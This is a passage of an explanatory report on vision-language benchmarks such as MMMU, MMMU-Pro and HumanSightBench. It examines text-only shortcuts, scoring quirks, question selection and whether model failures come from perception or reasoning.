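| Who answered | MMMU | ScienceQA | MathVista |
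|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.0 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o, without the pictures | 46.1 | 67.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o, with the pictures | 54.9 | 84.1 | 55.2 |
| Graduate students | 49.2 | 76.9 | 92.1 |

Including the pictures raised scores by only nine or ten points on MMMU and MathVista, and by about 16 on ScienceQA. GPT-4o also beat the graduate students on MMMU and ScienceQA, but on MMMU those students scored far lower than the seniors Yue and colleagues had tested in the seniors' own subjects.

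Huang and colleagues judged that 43.1% of the ScienceQA questions don't need their pictures. One asks whether a sable's or a New Zealand falcon's feet are adapted for grabbing prey, which anyone who knows what a falcon is can answer. The share was 5.4% for MathVista and 3.0% for MMMU, so unnecessary pictures can't explain most of GPT-4o's score of 46.1% on MMMU without images. To score that high by knowing some answers and guessing at random on the rest, it would have needed to know about 27% of the answers.

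Huang and colleagues suggest two other causes. The models may have seen the questions in training, and they may be good at guessing from the options. One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it couldn't see the image but that the stages normally occur in the order given by option A, which was correct.

Five models in the MMGist audit fared similarly, answering 51.2% of MMMU questions correctly from the text alone. Yuan and colleagues kept only 15.7% of MMMU's questions.

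Some of the overlap between scores with and without the pictures is due to chance, however. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a 1,500-question benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were exactly as accurate without the picture as with it. When the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the questions, so that any match was accidental, the figure was still 17.0%. On more than half of the questions with no gain, all three models were wrong both times. The small excess over chance came mostly from mathematics and science, where a model has more general knowledge to draw on.

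Huang and colleagues also tested whether correct answers given with the picture were well founded. They added two questions to each original, one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge required, and gave credit only when all three answers were right. GPT-4o's score on the MMMU questions fell from 54.9% to 25.1%, while the graduate students' fell from 49.2% to 38.1%. Requiring three correct answers lowers any score, so the useful result is that GPT-4o's fell much further than the students'. In one geometry problem, GPT-4o correctly worked out an angle of 145° but said that the figure contained five triangles instead of two.

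### Replacing the picture with a caption

A model can also use a picture without doing much visual reasoning. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) replaced the pictures given to Qwen3-VL-32B with descriptions written by another model, Qwen-VL-Max. Qwen3-VL-32B's scores on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista fell by less than 6.35%.

Yue and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, giving text-only models captions written by LLaVA-1.5. The captions barely helped, and the researchers concluded that MMMU required a deeper joint reading of image and text. The 2026 result suggests that the problem was poor captions. A good caption for the electronics question would list the two supply voltages and the two resistors, leaving only physics and arithmetic. Similarly, a short program could answer CLEVR's questions once it had a list of the objects.

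Much of the reasoning MMMU tests takes place in text, where language models are strongest. It can still be a good test of reasoning, but language models' rapid progress in text-only mathematics and science would carry over to it.

### How MMMU-Pro made the test harder

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, revised the test in three steps.

The team first removed questions that text-only models could answer. Four openly available language models tried each question ten times without the picture. A model passed a question if it answered correctly more than five times, and the team dropped any question that at least three of the four models passed. From the remainder, the team drew 1,800 questions, 60 per subject.

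Lucky guesses affect this rule much less than the any-of-27 rule in the DatBench audit. If the models guessed at random among four options on every try, the rule would remove about three questions in 100,000. If each model stuck to one random guess for all ten tries, it would remove about 5% of questions.

The team then increased the number of options from four to up to ten. GPT-4o wrote new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear link to their pictures, which left 1,730.

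Finally, annotators displayed each question with its options and picture on a screen, varied the fonts and backgrounds, and took a photograph or screenshot. The model receives only that image.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four sets of answers at each step. Yue and colleagues didn't retest people, so the students' scores on the new versions are estimates based on their MMMU answers.

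| Who answered | MMMU | Filtered, usually 4 options | Usually 10 options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Students, middle group | 82.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two columns. For GPT-4o it is 51.9%, about 17 points below its MMMU score. More than half of the total drop in GPT-4o's row came from the extra options. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this. If GPT-4o had known 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten, but it scored 54.0%. So it must have chosen some of the new wrong options on questions it had previously got right. Yue and colleagues noticed that models often pick the closest-looking option instead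 of working out an answer. Some of the added options may also be defensible, but the team had no human scores on the ten-option version to check this.

Putting the question inside the image lowered GPT-4o's score by another 4.3 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 14. Both models could read the text well, with GPT-4o copying it out at 92.3% accuracy and LLaVA-OneVision at 87.8%. Telling them to transcribe the question before answering made almost no difference.

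Working through a problem did improve scores on MMMU-Pro. In the ten-option version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when it answered directly and 55.0% when told to reason step by step. For GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning helped most in engineering and least in art and design.

### When the scoring program can't find an answer

Multiple choice avoids the problem of correct answers phrased in unexpected words, but the scoring program still has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. If MMMU's program can't find it, it picks an option at random, according to Yue and colleagues.

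Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured the effect on five small, openly available models by scoring the same replies under different rules. Picking a random option for unreadable replies, instead of marking them wrong, raised one model's MMMU score by about four points and another's by nine. It made no difference to models that reply with a clear letter. Neither rule is right in every case, because a model that states the correct option in words loses the mark if the program only looks for letters. Hasan and Lwowski also found that MMMU-Pro's program searches only the text after the last "Answer:", while MMMU's searches the whole reply, and that neither benchmark's paper mentions the change.

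Small differences between weaker models on these tests may therefore come from the scoring program. The program probably has little effect on the strongest models' scores, because those models follow the required format.

### MMMU-Pro saturated within two years

GPT-4o's 64.7% on the four-option questions dates from September 2024. By September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.64% on the same version, according to *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

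Vals AI's 90.64% isn't an official MMMU-Pro score, because Vals AI used the easier four-option version. It scored two versions of GPT-4o at 64.0% and 62.2%, close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues measured, so the comparison over time is fair. But the four-option version leaves out two of the three changes that made MMMU-Pro harder.

The top ten models on the leaderboard are within 2.5 points of each other, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point. Below the top ten, the test still distinguishes older and smaller models, whose scores go as low as 22.8%.

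Newer models have not raised the record. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88% in its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*. How a tester runs MMMU-Pro can affect the score more than which leading model it tests. According to LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.3% in Vals AI's test and 83.6% in Google's own.

### Can a quarter of the questions be faulty?

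The *DatBench* audit removed 420 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, or 24.3%, as mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurred to answer. A model that guessed at random on those questions and answered all the others correctly would average about 82% on the four-option version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost nine points higher.

Its score corresponds to 1,568 correct answers and 162 errors. Even if all 162 errors were among the 420 rejected questions, it would have chosen the official answer on the other 258.

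GPT-5.2, the judge that rejected the questions, scored 86.67% on Vals AI's leaderboard. That is about 230 errors, so it must have chosen the official answer on roughly 190 or more of the questions it had rejected.

One likely reason is that many of the rejected questions have milder faults than a wrong answer key. An ambiguous question may still have one option that most exam-takers would choose, and a newer model may be able to read a picture the judge considered too blurred.

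The judge was also strict by design. Joshi and colleagues had more questions than they needed, so they discarded doubtful ones and accepted that some valid hard questions would go too. GPT-5.2 rejected 49% of the questions it checked. In the MMGist audit, people reviewed questions that every model had failed and confirmed only 27.8% as defective, though those questions came from 18 benchmarks. Yue and colleagues' experts attributed only 2% of the GPT-4V errors they examined to the answer key.

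The audit gave GPT-5.2 only the 855 questions that all 27 small models had failed. Unanimous failure is weak evidence of a bad answer key, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the MMStar audit, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. Joshi and colleagues also marked multiple-choice questions more strictly than usual. They either removed the options or required the right choice under every ordering of them, which helps explain how all 27 models could fail half of the test. If they removed the options from some MMMU-Pro questions, that could have made those questions ambiguous.

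Leaked answers could also reconcile the figures. MMMU-Pro's questions and answers are public, and a model that had memorised them would match the answer key even where it is wrong. Researchers could check this by testing current models on questions whose keyed answers are confirmed to be wrong. A model that gave those answers much more often than chance was probably trained on them.

Without leakage, the scores limit how many answer keys can be wrong. If Claude Fable 5.1 matches a wrong key by luck a quarter of the time, its 162 errors allow for at most about 216 wrong keys, or an eighth of the test. The true number is probably lower, because some of the errors must be the model's own. The strict judge and the milder faults seem enough to explain most of the conflict, but some memorisation is still possible.

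### Tests that need sight and reasoning together

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* introduced VisReason to test reasoning that a caption can't easily support. Its 1,505 questions come from puzzle websites and Chinese civil service exams. The tasks include spotting the differences between two pictures, counting patterns, solving Sudoku puzzles, analysing board games and working out the rule behind a series of figures. The makers tried to exclude questions that depend on outside knowledge, but one task, guessing where a photograph was taken, surely needs some.

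Replacing the pictures with captions cut Qwen3-VL-32B's VisReason score by 48.12%. The drop must be relative to its original score, since the version of the model in the main results scored only 22.1%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for people and the two best models.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and box an object | 81.7 | 44.2 | 24.6 |
| Spot the difference | 77.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
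| Count patterns | 66.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| Reason about 3D shapes | 71.6 | 43.9 | 30.8 |
| Board games | 56.9 | 51.1 | 43.7 |
| Sudoku | 45.6 | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Locate a photograph | 80.0 | 76.0 | 52.5 |
| Combine clues | 74.8 | 68.5 | 43.2 |
| Infer a rule | 80.6 | 53.1 | 42.3 |
| Deduce a conclusion | 78.1 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Average | 71.4 | 47.5 | 35.5 |

VisReason can still separate models that score almost the same on the exam-style MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are less than a point apart on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro leaderboard but 12 points apart on VisReason.

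Some of the gap between models and people comes from the answer format. Two of the tasks require the model to draw boxes that overlap closely with the correct ones. Without those two, people average 69.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.3%, which narrows the gap from 24 points to 16. The ten graduate students who took the test also answered the kinds of question they were best at, while Gemini 3 Pro ran at a low reasoning setting to save money. GPT-5-mini gained five points when moved from the low setting to the high one. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

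*ZeroBench* goes further and includes only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so every model scored 0% at its release. Over the following year, the best score rose to 19% when a model had to be right at least once in five attempts, and to 6% when it had to be right all five times. The gap shows that the models often failed on questions they could sometimes solve.

The initial 0% exaggerates the models' weakness because the question selection guaranteed it. The 334 subquestions, which break the questions into smaller steps, give a better idea of the models' ability. According to the ZeroBench website, the best model at release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 81 of them correctly (24.3%).

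The highest score on LLM Stats' *ZEROBench* leaderboard, which collects published results, is 33%, which Meta reported for its model Muse Spark. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the model was allowed several attempts, so the score may not be comparable with either the 19% or the 6%.

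## Can current models see what people see easily?

The best models still miss things that most people see easily, but recent tests don't show how often this happens with ordinary pictures. *HumanSightBench*, which ByteDance's Seed team released in November 2026, consists of questions that ordinary adults could answer within a minute. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them, even with three tries at each. The team had removed questions that models already answered reliably, which partly explains the low score.

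### Three tests from 2024

By 2024, models were answering most VQA v2 questions correctly and improving quickly on exam questions. Three research groups went back to simpler visual tasks.

BLINK (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 classic computer vision problems into about 3,800 multiple-choice questions. One type involves judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People averaged 95.7%, and random guessing would score 38.1%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision model, scored 51.3%.

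*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MMVP benchmark to investigate why models miss things that people see easily. Many vision-language models use CLIP to turn a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model then reads. If CLIP produces nearly the same numbers for two visibly different pictures, the language model has little information to tell them apart. Tong and colleagues searched for such pairs, using a second network trained only on images to confirm that the pictures differed. They wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

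MMVP has 150 pairs of pictures, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both. People scored 95.7%, Google's Gemini 40.7% and GPT-4V 38.7%, and guessing scores 25%. VQA v2 also paired similar photographs, but MMVP's pairs are harder because Tong and colleagues chose pictures that CLIP confuses with each other.

*Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple shapes drawn by a program. Its seven tasks include counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models averaged about 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached about 78%. The models were nearly perfect when the shapes were further apart, so they could recognize a circle but misjudged exact positions when shapes touched or were crowded together.

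The best models have since become much better at some tasks of this kind. *HumanSightBench* includes 25 questions about following a line. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of them and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved 80%, where one success in three tries counted as solving a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved 28%.

### Tasks that small children can do

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests skills that people have before they learn much language. Its 388 questions cover 22 tasks in four groups: telling fine details apart, tracking lines, judging space and recognising visual patterns.

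Adults averaged 94.1. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7, which *BabyVision* places below six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists the scores of other models:

| Who answered | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4 |
| Doubao-1.8 (ByteDance) | 30.2 |
| Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking, the best open model | 22.2 |
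| Claude 4.5 Opus | 14.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are almost tied on MMMU-Pro but 15 points apart on these tasks. The puzzles in VisReason also separate models with nearly equal MMMU-Pro scores.

Scores on single tasks are more extreme. The best model scored 20.5% on counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while people scored 100%. Gemini scored 83.3% on tracing lines through intersections, while most other models scored zero. But the tasks average fewer than 18 questions each, so one more correct answer can raise a task score by almost six points.

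### PerceptionBench

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released PerceptionBench (Lin, Xie and colleagues) in July 2026. The researchers examined models' failures on 42 existing benchmarks and grouped the visual causes under ten abilities, such as counting, judging depth and reading text. They then assembled 3,000 questions, each meant to test just one ability.

*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard as of September 21, 2026. The 16 models scored between 32.5% and 59.7%. The table shows the top seven models and four of the ten abilities. "Hallucination" covers errors in which a model reports something the picture doesn't show.

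| Model | All questions | Counting | Locating things | Reading text | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 54.9 | 26.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 41.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 56.9 | 52.7 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 34.7 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.0 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 49.8 |
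| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0 | 43.6 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 50.6 |

The top six models are within five points of each other overall but have different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first and is the best at locating objects, but it has the lowest hallucination score in the table. It is therefore a better choice for pointing at objects than for recognizing when an object is missing.

### HumanSightBench

The Seed team built *HumanSightBench* around a definition of what people find easy. Each of its 2,876 questions had to pass five checks:

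- The wording is clear.
- There is only one correct answer.
- The picture alone supports that answer.
- Ordinary people can solve it.
- Nobody can work out the answer from the text alone.

For the fourth check, three adults other than the annotators who wrote the questions answered each one independently, without seeing any model's answer. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in on the original picture but not crop or edit it. A question passed if all three gave the verified answer and none called it ambiguous. If the team attributed a disagreement to one person's mistake, it could still keep the question after another independent review.

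The questions fall into seven categories. "Grounding" here means counting and finding things that fit an abstract description. For four of the eight models, the table gives the percentage of questions each solved at least once in three tries.

| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 164 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 11.6 |
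| Counting only | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Recognising objects, actions and colours | 201 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Telling fine details apart | 181 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 46.4 |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 29.7 |
| Understanding space | 172 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 33.1 |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 54.6 | 28.8 |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 57.9 |
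| All questions | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 37.2 |

Questions on reading text, shapes and charts make up 71% of the test, so the overall score mostly reflects those skills. Counting questions make up less than 5%.

One picture that models misread has a speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto". Four leading models each read it three times, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout", which would suit the bubble's jagged outline. In another picture, zigzag stripes form a panda, and the models answered cat, tiger or fox. They also said that a forward-facing cartoon fox was looking at the viewer, although its eyes looked left.

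These models probably detect the letters, stripes and faces, but they give the usual word, animal or gaze instead of the one in the picture. This resembles the old language priors, except that here both the picture and the text suggest the wrong answer. The Seed team warns that four examples can't show how common such errors are or what causes them.

In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 461 of the questions on every try, including 61.8% of the counting questions. Because the questions had passed human review, so many shared failures are good evidence that the models are weak at counting.

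But the counting questions are probably not all easy for people. One asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. The models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. To finish within 60 seconds, a person would have to count almost two matching rings per second. The rules were supposed to exclude questions that require extensive counting. The 300 questions about text in less common languages also seem hard for anyone who doesn't know the script.

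### What happens when a test keeps only the hard questions

After the five checks, the Seed team used models to remove saturated questions. This made the test more useful for comparing strong models, but it also means 65.6% isn't an estimate of how much of everyday seeing GPT-6 Astra gets right.

Suppose the team discarded a share s of the questions that had passed its checks, and that GPT-6 Astra would have solved all of those. If it scores a on the questions that remain, its accuracy on the whole set would be:

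s + (1 − s) × a

| Share of questions discarded | Accuracy on all questions, if 65.6% on the rest | Accuracy on counting, if 27.5% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 27.5 |
| Half | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Three-quarters | 91.4 | 81.9 |
| Nine-tenths | 96.6 | 92.8 |

The same published score could therefore come from a model that fails a third of easy questions or from one that fails about one in thirty. *HumanSightBench* doesn't give the number of discarded questions, so nobody can work out which row is closest. According to the paper, its scores describe the questions it kept and don't estimate how often models make errors in everyday use.

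The Seed team also added some types of question because it had seen models fail at them, so the set would have leaned towards models' weak points even if no questions had been discarded.

Selection can also change the ranking. The test leaves out questions that the screening models could solve, but it may still include some that other models find easy. Similarly, AdVQA was much harder for the model that workers had tried to fool than for its twin. The Seed team hasn't named its screening models, so the ranking could be unfair to some of the eight models.

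The questions are biased in people's favor, because the team revised or dropped those that its reviewers found hard. The team reports no overall human score, and three new people would probably miss some of the questions. Adults' score of 94.1 on *BabyVision* is a more informative baseline.

### Did PerceptionBench select its questions in the same way?

PerceptionBench also started from models' failures, but used them mainly to decide which abilities to test. According to *HumanSightBench*, Lin and colleagues traced the failures to particular abilities, wrote diagnostic questions for those abilities, and had people review the questions independently. Choosing abilities this way biases a test towards what models do badly, but less than deleting every question that models can solve.

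Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how much the choice of questions matters. Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools, runs its own tests of leading models, and *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (钟, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the results. The table compares them with scores on the two benchmarks, in per cent.

| Ability of GPT-5.6 Sol | Roboflow's tests | PerceptionBench | *HumanSightBench*, best of three tries |
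|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 73 | 62.4 | 10.7 |
| Reading text | 90.7 for whole passages, 82.5 for single details | 54.9 | 28.8 |

The same model counts correctly almost three-quarters of the time on one test and about a tenth of the time on another. The tests also differ in their pictures, scoring and settings, so question selection can't account for the whole gap. A claim such as "models can't count" needs to include what they were counting, because counting a few tablets on a tray is a different task from counting 106 matching rings among many others.

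### One success in three tries

*HumanSightBench* counts a model as correct on a question if any of its three answers is right, a measure called pass@3. This overstates how often the model would be right for someone who asks only once.

GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 score of 65.6% means that its average score on a single try must be between about 30% and 65.6%. The average would be about 30% if the model had the same chance p of getting any question right on each try, because its pass@3 score would then be 1 − (1 − p)³. It would be 65.6% if the model always solved some questions and never solved the rest. The model's three answers to the question about the rings were 56, 78 and 121, so it is not always consistent.

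Some testers instead count a task only if the model gets it right on every attempt. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 of 161 tasks (64%) right all three times. That is a stronger result than 65.6% would be on an equally difficult pass@3 test, which counts a task if any of three attempts is right.

### The size of the picture

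The Seed team gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the pictures at their original size, but resized them for Qwen-3.8-Max and Seed-Evolving. It therefore treats each score as the result for a model with a particular input setting.

Large images may have hurt GPT-5.6 Sol on *HumanSightBench*. Sol leads the PerceptionBench leaderboard but came sixth of eight on *HumanSightBench*, behind Kimi K2.6, which it beats by 17 points on PerceptionBench. After Roboflow found that Sol had drawn boxes in irrelevant parts of some pictures, OpenAI told Roboflow that Sol becomes unstable when images reach 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, especially at low reasoning settings, and recommended raising the reasoning setting or shrinking the picture first, as 钟 reports. If many of the Seed team's pictures were that large, Sol's score partly reflects this fault. Screening could also explain its low rank, if Sol was one of the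 models the team used to decide which questions to remove.

How a model looks at a picture also matters. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with about 27 billion parameters, to crop parts of a picture and look at them again. They trained it only on screenshots, where it had to find a particular button or field, and left the part of the network that processes images unchanged, then tested it on PerceptionBench.

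| What the model received, besides the picture and question | PerceptionBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more (before the training) | 46.6 |
| The positions and sizes of the crops, but not the crops | 49.9 |
| The crops at their original size | 52.2 |
| The crops, enlarged up to four times in each direction | 59.67 |

The last three rows use the same trained model and the same record of where it chose to look. Enlarging the crops raised the score by about 7.5 points, although enlargement adds no detail to the picture. This brought a fairly small open model level with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the official leaderboard, though the two ran under different conditions and the leaderboard entry may not have used zooming.

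So some failures of "seeing" come from not looking closely enough at the right place. The training raised the score from 48.5% to 61.8% on counting and from 49.5% to 63.4% on comparing things, but the model still got about two in five questions wrong. The people who checked *HumanSightBench* could also zoom, so a fairer comparison would let the models zoom too.

### Who made the tests

Several of these tests come from companies with their own models in the rankings. ByteDance tested its own Seed-Evolving, which came third of eight. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on PerceptionBench, and the group behind BabyVision included staff from Alibaba, whose Qwen3VL was the best open model. None of the companies' own models came first, which is mildly reassuring. But a company that designs a test around weaknesses it has studied can also train its next model to overcome them, which its competitors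 may not have done.

In *HumanSightBench*, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges whether each answer matches the reference. This avoids the problems of exact matching, but the Seed team has not published a human check of the model's judgments.

### The newest models

Neither PerceptionBench nor *HumanSightBench* has results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Other tests cover Gemini 4 and close predecessors of the other two. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* ranks GPT-6 Astra second of 63 models, with an average of 83.4% over five vision tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 14th, with 74.7%.

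Gemini 4 Carbon has matched people on a harder spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. The score measures how closely the drawing's rooms and connections match the real layout, from 0 for a random drawing to 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586. People find this task difficult, so the tie doesn't show that the model can see what people see easily.

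People still do much better than models on pictures whose parts form a figure only when seen together, such as a panda hidden in stripes. *GestaltBench* (2026) has 3,613 such items in 12 groups. A model gets credit for recognising the hidden figure but not for describing the dots or lines that form it. The best of 11 models averaged 29.69%, while seven people averaged 66.43%. The models answered 74% to 81% of the control questions correctly, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. Asking directly about the figure didn't close the gap.

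People miss a third of the figures, so this test doesn't measure easy seeing either. Its makers also had a reason to look for pictures that fool models, since they hope to use them in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

A model can also get most things in a picture right and still describe it wrongly. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) checks models' descriptions of pictures against lists of individual facts, some of them essential. The models got most facts right but often got at least one essential fact wrong. This is largely because small error rates add up across facts. A model that is right about each fact 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get ten facts all right only about 60% of the time.

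## When a model fails a visual reasoning problem, did it misread the image or reason badly?

When older and smaller models fail, they have usually misread the image. The strongest models of 2026 often describe the image correctly and still choose the wrong answer. But the methods behind both findings can't fully separate perception errors from reasoning errors, and they are least informative about the strongest models.

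### Why one score can't tell

Suppose a model must read a picture and then reason about it, and a mistake in either step gives a wrong answer. A model that reads 60% of the pictures correctly and never reasons badly will score 60%. So will a model that reads every picture correctly but reasons correctly only 60% of the time, and one that succeeds about 77% of the time at each step. Better vision would raise the first model's score but not the second's.

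A model can also make mistakes and still answer correctly. *Do You See Me* examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning and found that the model had misread the image in 29.0% of its correct answers, and that only 54.8% of its correct answers were free of errors.

Researchers have four main ways to separate the two abilities:

- Give the model a correct description, such as one of CLEVR's scene graphs, either instead of the image or alongside it.
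- Have the model describe the images first, then solve the problem with the help of its descriptions.
- Mark the description separately from the answer, and count how often a wrong answer follows a correct description.
- Give the model tools to crop, enlarge or rotate the image.

### Describing first, reasoning second

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried the describe-first method on puzzles that need almost no outside knowledge. The best-known puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a small block in the corner shows how far to rotate a green shape.

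The study used three tests in this style:

- Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours than ARC.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two sets of drawings, one of which shares a hidden concept, and asks which set a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows which objects make a board light up. The model must say whether a new group of objects would light it, would not, or whether the examples leave this open.

In the first stage, a model described each image without seeing the others, so no description could reveal a pattern across the examples. It was prompted to mention things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the second stage, a model tried to solve the puzzle from both the images and the descriptions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

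| Test | Model | Images only | Images and its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.00 | 73.00 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.00 | 34.50 |

The gains are 11 to 13 points, but the scores with descriptions are still low. Random guessing would score 50% on Bongard-LOGO. If ACRE's questions are scored individually, guessing among its three answers would score about 33%, so LLaVA-1.5 may have only improved from below chance to chance level there.

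When GPT-4o described the ACRE images and LLaVA-1.5 solved the problems from those descriptions, the score rose to 82.5%, close to the 93.0% that GPT-4o scored alone. On this test, most of the gap between the two models therefore came from perception.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to one of four steps: reading the examples, finding the rule, reading the test image, and applying the rule. They attribute approximately 80% of failures to the two reading steps. Adding up their counts for the three tests, with 200 sampled tasks in each column, gives this:

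| Outcome | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 104 |
| Perception error | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning error | 17 | 34 |

Perception errors made up 86% of failures with images only and 65% with descriptions. But the number of reasoning errors doubled when models had descriptions, probably because each failure was labelled by the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread the examples and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted only as a perception error. With descriptions there were 41 fewer perception errors but only 24 more correct answers. So the 80% figure is the share of failures that began with misreading, and correct reading would have fixed a smaller share.

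The size of the share also depends on the test and the model. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) blames perception for 51.3% of the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on MathVista. On VisReason's puzzles, perception and reasoning errors together made up roughly 90% of mistakes, and the reasoning errors were mostly wrong rules or invented inferences, according to *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*

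GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models by now, so the study says little about whether current ones fail in the same way.

### Marking the description separately

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested newer models on 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests. The model has to picture objects in three dimensions, rotate figures, fill in a missing cell of a matrix, find the odd one out or continue a sequence. Some puzzles use geometric shapes and others use pictures of real things. For example, one sequence shows a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the answer is an adult frog. Every puzzle has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

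The table gives average accuracy over the five categories, in per cent.

| Who answered | Geometric shapes | Real things |
|---|---|---|
| 17 older or smaller models, average | 26.8 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| People | 90.3 | 97.7 |

Some of the gap may come from the test conditions. The team shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, about 500 by 500. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the other commercial models could write only 1,024, which may have cut some of their reasoning short.

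To separate perception from reasoning, the team chose 209 puzzles about real things whose content people could fully describe without giving away the rule. GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description of each puzzle, and human annotators corrected it. Five models then had to describe each puzzle, reason about it and answer it in one reply. GPT-5.2 judged whether each model's description matched the reference.

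The last column of this table follows from the published counts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All answers correct | Descriptions judged correct | Answers correct after a correct description | Answers correct after a faulty description |
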